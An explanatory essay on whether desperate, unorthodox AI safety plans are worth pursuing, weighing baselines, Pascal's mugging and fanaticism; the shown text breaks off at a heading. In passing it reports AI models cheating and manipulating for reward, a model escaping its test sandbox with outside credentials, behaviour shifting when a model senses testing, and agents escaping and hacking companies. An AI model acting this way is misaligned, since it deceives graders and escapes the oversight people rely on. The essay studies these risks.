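# Whether to pursue an unorthodox, hard-to-verify AI safety plan when no better one exists

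## What is the question, and why does it arise in AI safety?

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The leading AI companies want to build systems that can do anything a person can do, and many researchers expect that effort to lead to superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how hard a superintelligence would be to align. Some of the most pessimistic think that every known technique will fail, and a few people argue that if nothing else has a chance, even an odd plan that nobody can check in advance is worth pursuing. Critics reply that this reasoning leads to bad plans, draws people away from better work and can itself cause harm.

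In this debate, a plan is a stated chain of steps from the present to a world that has survived advanced AI, not just a research topic that might help with one of the steps. A plan is unorthodox if it rests on ideas that most researchers in the field do not work on or accept. It is hard to verify if no test or proof can show that it will work before people must rely on it. A plan can have one of these properties without the other. For example, AI-assisted alignment, the strategy of having AI systems do much of the research needed to align more capable successors, is orthodox but hard to verify, because nobody can confirm ahead of time that the successors will turn out as intended.

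### Why some researchers expect alignment to be very hard

Developers train an AI system by trial and error rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out that the people who set the scores are sometimes confused or misinformed. When they reward a wrong answer because it looks right to them, they unintentionally train the system to deceive.

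Current models increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get high scores, and penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

Cheating of this kind is an ordinary engineering problem as long as people can notice and correct it. Pessimists give two reasons for thinking that people could do neither with a superintelligence.

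One reason the question arises in AI safety is that a first serious failure may be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from disasters, as when they build a stronger bridge after one falls, but an AI takeover might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own control what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them, even an American president, would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

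The other is that tests on weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Karnofsky uses several comparisons to explain why. Lance Armstrong looked unusually clean for years because he hid his doping well, and testers have the same trouble telling an AI system that behaves well from one that only appears to. King Lear had to judge his daughters while he still held power. Similarly, good behaviour while humans are in control is weak evidence of how AI systems will behave once they are in control, and nobody can run a clean trial of that handover. Studying today's systems to learn about more capable ones is like studying human medicine in lab mice. Preparing for a system far beyond human ability is like planning for first contact with extraterrestrials, a comparison Karnofsky regards as hardly even an analogy.

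The Armstrong worry began as a thought experiment, but there are now measurements that bear on it. Before Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The model could solve most of them only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. It also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic's audits of the model's internal signals are consistent with this. The company's figures are somewhat unclear, but on the plain reading given in *Anthropic should measure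 the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% in three earlier models.

Better alignment would produce a fall from 39% to 3.1%, but so would a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, as cheema complains, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement would hold outside the test.

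### How pessimism turned into a question about what to do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked on alignment for years before the large AI companies did. In late 2021 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". He thought the only options left were to hope for a miracle, meaning a development that his model of the problem did not allow for, and to prepare for it without knowing what form it would take. He expressed the same outlook more starkly in his April 2022 post "Death With Dignity". By the middle of that year neither he nor Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, was focusing on alignment research, because both thought their earlier lines of work were too slow for the time they believed was left. MIRI staff kept asking others for long shots, meaning projects that would probably fail but would help a lot if they succeeded. They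 preferred these to projects that were more likely to succeed but would not help in the situation they expected.

Soon after Yudkowsky's remarks of 2021, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *What would we do if alignment were futile?* assumed for the sake of argument that he was right. On that assumption, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks, would arrive soon, alignment research would be nowhere near ready, and the first AGI would therefore be misaligned. The post, which its author no longer endorses, considered two responses. The first was to spend more on alignment research. If the world spent $2 billion a year instead of $100 million, and if progress grew with the square root of spending, five years of work would achieve what would otherwise take 22. The author admitted to making these numbers up. The second was to delay AGI,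 by means ranging from persuading OpenAI's leaders to export controls to sanctions or even war against countries that broke agreed limits on research.

The post warned that false alarms do harm and that most of the available interventions are costly or destructive. It said it was therefore urgent to find out whether the grim view was correct, in a form that intelligent outsiders could check. One commenter who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism worried that readers were going past "seems very dire" to "seems totally hopeless". The difference affects how much harm a bad plan could do. Call the probability that things go well if nobody pursues the plan the baseline chance. A bad plan could destroy a baseline chance of 2%, but if the chance were already zero, no plan could make survival less likely.

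### The no-alternative argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning in favour of an unorthodox plan runs as follows.

1. If alignment fails, the result is catastrophic: human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control.
2. Every known strategy for avoiding that result will almost surely fail.
3. This plan has some chance of working.
4. Trying it costs little compared with what is at stake.
5. Therefore people should try it.

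Failure would be catastrophic only if AI systems could become powerful enough to overpower human institutions and people could not recover afterwards. If early failures turn out to be small and correctable, people will have time to learn from them, and the pressure to gamble on a hard-to-verify plan will go away.

The claim that every known strategy will almost surely fail is much stronger than the claim that alignment is hard. It has to cover strategies that do not try to solve alignment, such as halting development, and combinations of methods that would each fail alone but might do better together. For the conclusion to follow, ideas nobody has had yet must also be hopeless, because they contribute to the baseline chance of success. Commenters on the futility post argued over this point. One said that ten years earlier he would have given SpaceX's Starship rocket about a 2% chance, and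 argued that problems always look impossible before somebody solves them. The post's author replied that engineers already knew such a rocket could work in principle, and that a fairer comparison might be proving this year that P=NP, a famous open problem in mathematics, when no such proof may exist. Nobody has a good method for estimating the chance that undiscovered ideas will work, which is a reason to be wary of "almost surely" in either direction.

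Defenders of an unorthodox plan need some reason to think that each step could work. Being impossible to rule out doesn't give the plan a useful chance of success, because the same is true of any number of plans, including pairs that recommend opposite things. The plan also needs to work in the cases where everything else fails, since a plan that succeeds only where alignment proves easy adds nothing.

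Trying an unorthodox plan has downsides more serious than the money spent. Skilled people are scarce, governments may stop trusting a field that backs eccentric schemes, and some plans could themselves cause a disaster. High stakes do not make these downsides small, because several of them would lower the chance of survival, which the plan is meant to raise.

Even if all four premises hold, they only support trying some long shot. The conclusion "try it" also requires that no other long shot would make better use of the same people.

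### How far informed people disagree in late 2026

How much force all this has depends on the baseline chance, and estimates of that chance lie very far apart.

MIRI's researchers are at the pessimistic end of the range. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods is human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares put the same view most bluntly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For the book's anniversary, on 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's incidents in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, including the AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI and went on to hack other companies. But even MIRI's view doesn't quite support the premise that nothing else can work, because Bensinger and colleagues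 list among their main points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. Their despair is about alignment techniques, so anyone who cites MIRI's pessimism in favour of a strange technical plan has to explain why the policy response MIRI prefers is hopeless too.

Christiano's estimates are lower, but still high. He told his Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes for a much lower figure because he does not expect them to go quite that fast, and he stresses that any such number is subjective, with no model or set of past cases behind it. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he put the risk for the next year alone nearer to 10% than to 1%. By Patel's summary, Christiano also thinks that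 no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying failure is almost certain. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers should probably slow down immediately, a drastic but conventional recommendation.

Anthropic publishes its own rating of the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and the rating has worsened. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". On 1 September 2026, the company raised the rating to "low rather than very low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It kept the rating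 at low for Mythos 5.2 in November.

Outside checks on this rating are limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the underlying argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. They disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that they questioned the method and affirmed that the risk is low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he tentatively agreed about Mythos 5.2.

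Anthropic's rating of "low" and Christiano's coin flip are estimates of different things. Anthropic rates particular models that exist now. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, which is what someone worried about superintelligence expects. A reader can therefore accept the company's rating and still think a superintelligence would be very dangerous.

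Others are more optimistic. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Craig Kaplan, an entrepreneur who has built AI systems since the 1980s, told Shapira that he puts the probability of doom at 10% and believes networks of AI systems checking one another could lower it to below 0.01%. In another of Shapira's debates, the economist Noah Smith gave a probability of 0.1%, according to the recording's title.

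The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the view of intelligence behind such numbers. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander, quotes his objection that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated upwards without limit. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied in October that he needs no such theory, because GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will pass humans. Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom. If Pinker is right about intelligence, the no-alternative argument fails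 at its first premise.

The spread matters because two careful people can agree about every detail of a plan and still reach opposite verdicts on it. Suppose a plan would save the world in 1% of the cases where everything else fails, but pursuing it removes a tenth of whatever chance of survival there was before. Someone who puts that earlier chance at 1% would conclude that the plan nearly doubles it, while someone who puts it at 50% would conclude that the plan lowers it by more than four percentage points.

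### Thinking about a plan, funding it, carrying it out

People who argue over whether to "pursue" an unorthodox plan often mean different things by the word. Some mean examining the plan by writing it down, looking for flaws, and asking others to criticize it. Others mean paying researchers to work on it for some years, and still others mean carrying it out.

The premise that little is lost by trying is easy to accept when trying only means thinking about a plan. An afternoon spent on a strange idea takes almost nothing from other work, and its author can drop the idea if it is bad. The exceptions are ideas that are dangerous to publish. Funding a plan takes money and, more importantly, years of work from people who could have done something else, so the plan has to be better than the alternatives as well as have some chance of working. Carrying out a plan can affect everyone, including people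 who never accepted the pessimism that motivated it, and may be irreversible.

The comments under the futility post show how quickly unorthodox plans can become drastic. One reader suggested steering AI research towards systems that would do visible but survivable harm, on the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001, so that governments would recognise the danger in time. Another wrote that, if convinced that any AI would destroy the world, he would want governments to dismantle supercomputers, shut the major chip factories and confiscate game consoles. Discussing these ideas does little harm, but carrying out the first would mean deliberately causing a catastrophe based on a forecast that most alignment researchers did not share.

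Funding a plan can also be justified on much weaker premises than the argument supplies. The Alignment Research Center works on what Wiblin calls a theoretical backup plan, in case today's alignment methods fail completely. Christiano, who leads that work, does not think that everything else is almost sure to fail. A substantial risk of failure is reason enough to pay for a backup, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The claim that all is otherwise lost is needed only for plans too costly or dangerous to justify on ordinary grounds, which are mostly plans that someone proposes to carry out.

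## How does a plan's chance of success determine its value?

A plan so drastic that only the lack of an alternative could justify it may also destroy a world that would have survived without it. Whether anyone should carry it out therefore depends on three probabilities, and its chance of working is not enough to decide.

### The gain in the chance of survival

Let b be the baseline chance of survival without the plan, p the chance that the plan rescues a possible future that would otherwise be lost, and h the chance that it ruins one that would otherwise be saved.

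If people carry out the plan, there are two routes to survival. Things might have been going to go well anyway and the plan does no fatal damage, which has probability b(1 − h). Or things were going to go badly and the plan works, which has probability (1 − b)p. The gain is the sum of these minus the chance that was there already:

gain = b(1 − h) + (1 − b)p − b = (1 − b)p − bh

Suppose p is 1%, so the plan rescues one doomed world in a hundred. The table gives the gain in percentage points for several values of b and h. All the numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for a real plan.

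| Chance of ruining a world otherwise saved (h) | Gain if b = 1% | Gain if b = 20% | Gain if b = 50% | Break-even value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.98 | +0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | +0.89 | −1.2 | −4.5 | about 9% |
| 50% | +0.49 | −9.2 | −24.5 | about 2% |

In the bottom row, the plan ruins half of the worlds that would have been fine without it. With a baseline estimate of 1%, there are so few of these worlds that the plan still raises the chance of a good outcome by about half a percentage point, but with an estimate of 20%, it lowers that chance by about nine points.

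Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even baseline, b = p/(p + h). In terms of odds, the plan helps if the odds of survival without it are lower than p to h. If p is 1% and h is 50%, those odds must be lower than 1 to 50. Shrinking p and h by the same factor reduces the amount at stake but doesn't change the break-even point. A plan with p at 0.1% and h at 5% therefore takes as much pessimism to justify as the plan in the bottom row.

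It is easy to overstate p because it covers only worlds where everything else fails. Suppose a plan "works" in 10% of all worlds, and 20% of worlds would be fine without it. If nine in ten of the plan's successes fall in worlds that would have been fine anyway, it rescues only 1% of all worlds. Dividing that by the 80% of worlds where everything else fails gives a p of 1.25%.

### Why the baseline decides so much

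Each row of the table holds the plan fixed, and in two of the three rows the gain turns into a loss as b rises. Much of the disagreement over desperate gambles is therefore about b. Christiano's "coin flip" implies a baseline near 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can. At that baseline, a plan avoids lowering the overall chance of success only if it is at least as likely to save a world that would otherwise be lost as to ruin one that would otherwise be saved. Few drastic plans could meet that standard.

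At the other extreme, when the baseline is very low, almost any plan has a positive gain. If p is 1% and the baseline is below about 0.99%, the gain is positive even if h is 100%, meaning the plan is certain to destroy every world that would have survived. This helps explain why very pessimistic people take seriously proposals that look insane to everyone else. They can be just as careful about harm and still favor such a plan, because they think so few worlds would survive without it.

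But the baseline b has to include every route to survival. Someone who has no hope for any alignment technique but gives a 5% chance to an international halt on AI development has a baseline of at least 5%. Even at 5%, the plan in the bottom row lowers the chance of survival by about 1.5 percentage points.

A small chance that one is too pessimistic can also reverse the verdict on a plan. The gain is linear in b, so a person who is unsure of the baseline should use the probability-weighted average of the values they consider possible, provided p and h are the same in each case. Someone who is 90% confident that the baseline is 1% and gives the remaining 10% to a baseline of 20% has an average of 2.9%. At that average, the plan with h at 50% lowers the chance of survival by about half a percentage point, whereas at a baseline of 1% it would raise it.

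### When some failures are worse than others

The formula counts survival as 1 and every failure as 0. That is reasonable if the only question is whether humanity survives, but it treats a catastrophe next year as no worse than one in thirty years. If humanity has no chance of surviving without the plan, the formula rates any plan with some chance of working as an improvement, however soon its failure would kill everyone. People who expected to live those thirty years would object, as would anyone who hoped to use the time to find a better plan.

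Some failures might also be worse than extinction, such as a future full of suffering that nobody can end. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of saving a world that would otherwise be lost and a 0.1% chance of giving it such a future, which is ten times as far below extinction in value as survival is above it. The expected good and harm in that world cancel, so the plan is worth nothing even to someone who is sure that all is otherwise lost. Anyone who thinks such futures are possible can't use the simple formula for a plan that makes them more likely.

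### Opportunity cost

A plan with a positive gain is better than leaving its people idle, but they could usually do something else. The plan should therefore be compared with the best other use of their time. If a team could add 0.49 points to the chance of survival by pursuing the plan and 0.6 points by working on the security of AI laboratories, choosing the plan would leave the chance of survival 0.11 points lower than it could have been.

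The value of the best alternative also depends on the baseline. Suppose a conventional project harms nothing and would rescue 2% of the otherwise lost worlds if alignment is moderately hard, but only 0.1% if alignment is extremely hard. Someone with a baseline of 20% expects a gain of 1.6 percentage points from it, while someone with a baseline of 1% expects about 0.1 and would prefer the strange plan. The premise that every known strategy will almost surely fail therefore makes the plan's harms look small and the competing projects look useless.

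Opportunity costs differ between resources and between people. A mathematician who could lead an established research programme gives up much more by joining an unorthodox project than someone whose skills suit only that project. Extra help usually matters less in a crowded field, so the hundredth person on a popular approach may add less than the first person on a neglected one. This is a reason to put a few people on long shots at any baseline, as long as h is small.

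### Counting progress in log odds

When the chance of survival is near zero, probability is a poor measure of progress. A project that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled it, but both figures round to zero, so the people doing the work may feel they have achieved nothing. In April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed measuring contributions in log odds instead.

If b is the chance of survival, the odds of survival are b/(1 − b). The base-2 logarithm of the odds, x, expresses them in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds. Even odds are zero bits, while a 0.1% chance is about minus ten. The chance of survival in terms of x is 1/(1 + 2⁻ˣ). Plotting this chance against x gives the logistic success curve, which is S-shaped: nearly flat when survival is very unlikely, steep around 50%, and nearly flat again when survival is almost certain.

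One bit, or a doubling of the odds, raises the chance of survival by an amount that depends on the starting chance. It adds 0.1 percentage points at 0.1%, 16.7 points at 50%, and half a point at 99%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned out, when he thought the chance was nearer to 50%, because effort matters most where the curve is steep.

The case for counting in bits is that small improvements can build on one another. Suppose survival requires clearing two independent obstacles, each with a 3% chance, for an overall chance of 0.09%. Doubling the chance of clearing one doubles the total, and doubling both quadruples it. Either improvement alone adds little, but each is worth about one bit, whichever comes first. Starting from a 0.1% chance, doubling the odds ten times brings the chance to just over half. The tenth doubling adds about 167 times as much as the first,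 but it would have added very little without the previous nine.

Log odds are useful for judging whether work is making progress when success is still far off, or for comparing contributions among people who disagree about b. They are misleading for choosing between gambles. Suppose the baseline chance of survival is 0.1%. A safe project is certain to double the odds, while a risky one has a 1% chance of raising the chance of survival to 50% and otherwise does nothing. In expected bits, the safe project is ten times better, since it yields one bit and the risky one yields a 1% chance of about ten. But the safe project adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, while the risky one adds about 0.5, five times as much.

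The error comes from averaging the logarithms. Calculating the overall chance of survival first and then converting it to bits gives the gamble about 2.6 bits and ranks the two projects correctly. A person who wants the best chance of survival should choose by the gain in probability, which is also the right measure for comparing efforts aimed at different scenarios. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, with a baseline chance of survival of 0.1% in one and 50% in the other. One bit gained in the second scenario then adds about 167 times as much probability as one bit gained in the first. Whether a low baseline also justifies taking bigger risks is a separate question about variance, the spread of a strategy's possible results.

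### Pascal's mugging

The chances considered so far have been small but not absurdly small. Critics sometimes say that people who work on unlikely ways of saving the world have fallen for a trick called Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gave the best-known version, a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger.

The mugger first offers to come back the next day with double the contents of Pascal's wallet, and when Pascal refuses, he raises the offer to ten times. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his promise at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses, sensibly, because a stranger is less likely to keep a bigger promise. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them as promised. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Only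 then does the mugger offer him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal.

Pascal judges options by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. He also thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. To him, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is therefore worth 100 days, and he would give up only one day for it. He finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet.

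Pascal's mugging works because the prize can grow without limit while the probability stays fixed. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) moved the scene to a pub, where the stranger asks for a pint of beer and supports his request with plausible claims about the long-term future and the tiny effects everyday actions might have on it. This version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require magic.

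People who work on AI safety often argue that their work can't be a Pascal's mugging because the probability of doom is high. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2026 that this argument fails. He imagined that God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and that a stranger offers to make it land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell gives you no reason to pay, because the chance that the stranger can affect the coin is minute. Likewise, the case for AI safety work depends on the chance that the work averts doom, however high the chance of doom itself is.

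The gain formula leads to the same conclusion. As the baseline falls towards zero, the gain approaches p but never exceeds p. So even if the world is certain to be lost otherwise, a plan with almost no chance of success has almost no value.

Thornley still thinks that an individual's chance of averting doom is high enough to take seriously, partly because most of his readers are connected to presidents and the heads of AI companies through only a few acquaintances. One commenter observed that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it, and Thornley agreed that both should be counted. Another defended the original answer as a claim about governments, arguing that a government can probably do something about a high risk, so the size of the risk comes much closer to settling the matter.

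### How small is too small?

Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that nobody should dismiss a chance of one in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging, because people routinely act on such chances and others consider them prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million has an engine failure that leads to a fatal crash. Airlines still put pilots through simulated engine failures, and most passengers are glad that they do. The chance that an asteroid large enough to destroy civilisation will hit the Earth this century is roughly one in a million to one in ten million, and astronomers look for such asteroids anyway. In a large election, the chance that one vote decides the result can also be below one in a million.

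In most of these cases, the contribution of any single precaution is even smaller. A pilot who skips a training session will very probably never need it. So Lewis's examples pass Thornley's test, which is about the difference an action makes.

Airlines know the rate of engine failure because they have counted failures over many millions of hours, and they know that engine-failure drills work because pilots have landed safely on one engine. A person who gives an unorthodox plan a one-in-a-million chance has no such record to base the estimate on. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* treats this as a reason to set some tiny probabilities to zero, because when the evidence can't distinguish one in a million from one in a trillion, calculations that depend on the difference have little support.

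*Some thoughts on fanaticism* raises a different objection to everyday examples such as seatbelts, which people wear against a risk of death of about one in a million per 500 miles driven. Putting on a seatbelt takes almost no effort, so the habit does not show that anyone would, or should, make large sacrifices for odds like that. Lewis's cases are less open to this objection because pilot training and asteroid surveys cost substantial sums, but none requires a person to give up anything close to everything they have.

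The size of a chance also depends on how actions are grouped. Lewis estimates that crossing a road once without looking both ways carries a roughly eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who ignored risks of that size would never look, and over a lifetime of crossings the danger would become considerable. Lewis suggests that a chance deserves attention if it exceeds one in a million on at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions.

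For a plan, the natural group is everyone who works on it. If a hundred people pursue a plan that adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival, each adds 0.01 points on average, and it would be odd to tell all of them not to work on it because their individual shares are small. An example from earlier in this debate assumed a 10% chance that someone builds a superintelligence within a century, and a team of five whose careers raise the chance of solving the safety problem by 0.3 percentage points. Together the five make a difference of 0.03 percentage points, or 0.006 each, which is sixty times Lewis's threshold. The assumptions may be much too generous, and critics of the example should dispute them directly.

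### Fanaticism

When a plan's chance of success is somewhere below one in a million, ordinary prudence stops being a guide, and philosophers disagree about what should replace it. Fanaticism, as they use the term, is the view that any chance of a good, however tiny, outweighs any certain good, however great, if the uncertain good is large enough. This view follows from assumptions that are hard to give up, although its name makes it sound plainly wrong.

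Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the difficulty with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years at a probability another 0.1% lower, and so on. After 50,000 trades, each of which looked excellent, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and you die that night.

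Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles has at least one of three implausible implications in a story like this. A "reckless" theory, roughly what others call a fanatical one, implies that the whole series of trades is worth making. A "timid" theory implies that one of the trades is not, so it sometimes permits turning down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a minute drop in its probability. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

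Timidity and recklessness both have troubling consequences. Some timid theories put a ceiling on the value of good outcomes. If good things in distant galaxies have already brought the universe near that ceiling, then helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty today would be worth almost nothing. A reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any certain finite reward, and it conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another.

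Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that fanaticism is the lesser evil. His central example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other funds research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

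Wilkinson grants that this seems absurd, but he does not trust the reaction. Experiments have found that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. People who can't feel the difference between those rates are poor judges of a probability of one in 10^100. He also admits that an opponent could reject one of the devil's trades, so he adds other arguments. One starts from the principle that the better of two gambles stays better when every prize in both is multiplied by the same number. He argues that people who reject fanaticism must either give up this principle or let absurdly small differences in probability decide between gambles.

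His case is not conclusive. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an overview on the website utilitarianism.net, points out that some of the principles behind such arguments contradict one another. One is that people should ignore uncertainty about distant places they cannot affect. Another is that they should prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The two together imply fanaticism for gambles with finitely many possible results. But they are inconsistent when extended to gambles with infinitely many, so at least one of them is false as a general rule.

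Bradley Monton argues the opposite in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019). He says people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because always following expected value will in some situations leave them needlessly poor and close to death. He calls this policy Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Part of his case is that people live only once. Following expected value works over a long series of independent bets, but no human life is long enough for it to work on bets with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of winning.

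Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that with so many people making so many decisions, even very unlikely bets eventually succeed. This reply works better for malaria charities than for AI, where Monton has the stronger argument. Bets on how the first superintelligence turns out all depend on a single event, and if it goes badly, there may be nobody left to make more bets.

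Discounting also has technical problems. If the possible results of an action are described in enough detail, each one is very improbable, and a person who ignored them all would have no basis for a decision. Discounters therefore need a rule for grouping improbable results. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that one way of choosing this rule leads back to fanatical verdicts. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, "permissivism", which allows a person's preferences to be incomplete and doesn't require them to be either fanatical or anti-fanatical.

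### Which real plans the dispute touches

Plans with a 1% or even a 0.01% chance of success are outside this dispute. Lewis suggests that one in ten billion is reasonably Pascalian and that one in a hundred definitely is not. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends discounting, accepts an estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety reduces the risk of extinction by about one in 100,000, and puts that above any plausible threshold for discounting. It would ignore a reduction of one in 10^20 from an independent researcher's work.

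A plan with a 0.01% chance of success can be worthwhile without the astronomical stakes that Pascal's muggings rely on. About eight billion people are alive now, so a net gain of 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, not counting people yet to be born. If malaria nets save a life for roughly $4,000, the figure used in that essay, the plan would be a better use of money than nets at any cost below about $3.2 billion. At one in a million, the limit falls to $32 million. These limits account for the good the money could do elsewhere, but they depend on the gain after subtracting harms, so a plan with a high p may still have negative value if h is too high.

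The dispute matters when a plan's chance of success is much smaller than its supporters believe. A plan with ten steps, each with an even chance of working if the earlier ones have worked, has about a 0.1% chance overall. If each step has a one-in-ten chance, the overall chance is one in ten billion. A plan's author might guess "probably around 1%" in either case, but only the second plan is open to the charge of Pascal's mugging.

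Comparing two plans with the same aim doesn't usually require a view on fanaticism either. If both would achieve survival and neither requires any other sacrifice, the one with the higher overall chance is better, and a fanatic and most of their critics can agree on that. They disagree when a plan with a minute chance requires a large and certain sacrifice. If the future could hold 10^24 people, which is the main estimate in the work the essay discusses, then by expected value alone it is worth letting a person die today to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10^24. The same reasoning could justify a war or the loss of many lives for a plan with a one-in-ten-billion chance. Monton's discounting would rule that out, but a defender of fanaticism could reject the plan only by finding an error in the estimate of harm.

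## When does being far behind justify a riskier plan?

A side that expects to lose has a reason to take risks that a side that expects to win should avoid, because playing safe may reduce the margin of defeat without preventing it. Some people who think humanity is failing at alignment use the same reasoning to defend plans with a wide range of possible results, even plans that would do worse on average than ordinary research.

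### Why a wider spread can help

Imagine that people survive only if alignment research has made a certain amount of progress by the time the first superintelligence arrives. Nobody can measure progress on a single scale like this, but the simplification shows how the effect works. Let d be the shortfall, meaning the distance from the average expected result up to the threshold. Let σ be the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average (the variance is its square). If the possible results form a bell curve, or normal distribution, then

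chance of success = 1 − Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. A side that expects to finish two units short, with a standard deviation of 1, succeeds 2.3% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation puts the threshold only one standard deviation away, and the chance rises to 15.9%.

| Average result | Chance of success if σ = 1 | Chance of success if σ = 2 |
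|---|---|---|
| 3 units short | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 2 units short | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Exactly at the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| 2 units ahead | 97.7% | 84.1% |

A riskier plan has a wider spread of outcomes, which makes both very bad and very good results more likely. A side that is behind loses little from the very bad ones, because it would usually have failed anyway. A side that is ahead would have avoided many of those failures with a safer plan.

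A wider spread of outcomes can therefore be worth a lower average. A project that averages three units short of success with a standard deviation of 2 succeeds almost three times as often as one that averages two units short with a standard deviation of 1. The first project keeps its advantage until its average falls to four units short. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) similarly advises sports teams with a lower expected score than their opponent to accept more variance, even if their expected score drops further.

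*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) gives the variance of the total score as 9.6 for ten two-point shots and 21.6 for ten three-point shots. Those figures fit a team that makes 60% of its two-point shots and 40% of its three-point shots, so both kinds average 1.2 points per shot. If that team needs 18 points from its last ten shots, it succeeds 4.6% of the time with two-point shots and 16.6% of the time with three-point shots. If it needs only six points, it succeeds 98.8% of the time with two-point shots and 95.4% of the time with three-point shots.

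### Bold play

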